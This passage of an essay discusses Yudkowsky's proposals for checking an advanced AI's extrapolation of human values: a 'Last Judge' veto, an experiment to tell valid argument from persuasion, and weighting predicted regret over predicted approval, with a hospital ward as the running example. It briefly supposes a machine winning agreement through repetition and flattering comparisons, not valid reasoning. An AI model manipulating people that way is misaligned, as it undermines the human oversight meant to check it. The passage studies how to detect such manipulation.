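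The remaining check is to show the machine's conclusions to people who can feel. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He worries that this would let people from the past veto the future. He thinks that if Americans in 1800 had seen the year 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The judge's horror would be evidence that something might be wrong, but it could also be a prejudice that later generations would be glad to lose. The judge may also be unable to understand the outcome at all, and then a yes would be little evidence that the outcome is good.

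Explaining the outcome to the judge creates a further problem. Suppose the committee reads the machine's case for the ward and stops feeling disgusted. The argument may have shown the members that they had no reason for their disgust, or it may have worn the disgust down by repetition and flattering comparisons. In both cases they would say they now agreed. Arbital separates valid arguments from those that merely change minds by using standards that people would endorse, but a machine would have to predict those standards too. Yudkowsky would avoid the problem by having his system stay silent, although people could then not check its reasons. He thinks people should develop their own philosophies instead of arguing with a forecast of their wishes.

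An experiment could partly separate persuasion from correction. Before seeing any argument, people would say which kinds of influence they consider unfair. Researchers would randomly divide them into three groups. The first would read the machine's best case for the ward, the second would read its best case against, and the third would get the same facts with no argument and spend time with patients and nurses. If all three groups reached similar views and still held them a year later, the choice of argument probably made little difference. If the first two groups moved in opposite directions, agreement with the machine would be poor evidence that it was right. The experiment would also need people the machine hadn't already influenced, who would be hard to find if most of the town asked it for advice every day.

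For conclusions that none of these checks can test, Yudkowsky suggests giving warnings more weight than recommendations. If people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody now understands, that is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes that exist. By the same reasoning, the hospital should take seriously a prediction that people would deeply regret the ward, even if nobody could follow the explanation, but it should not open the ward because of an equally obscure prediction that they would come to approve of it. However, patients may die while the hospital waits, and the machine may be wrong about the regret as well.
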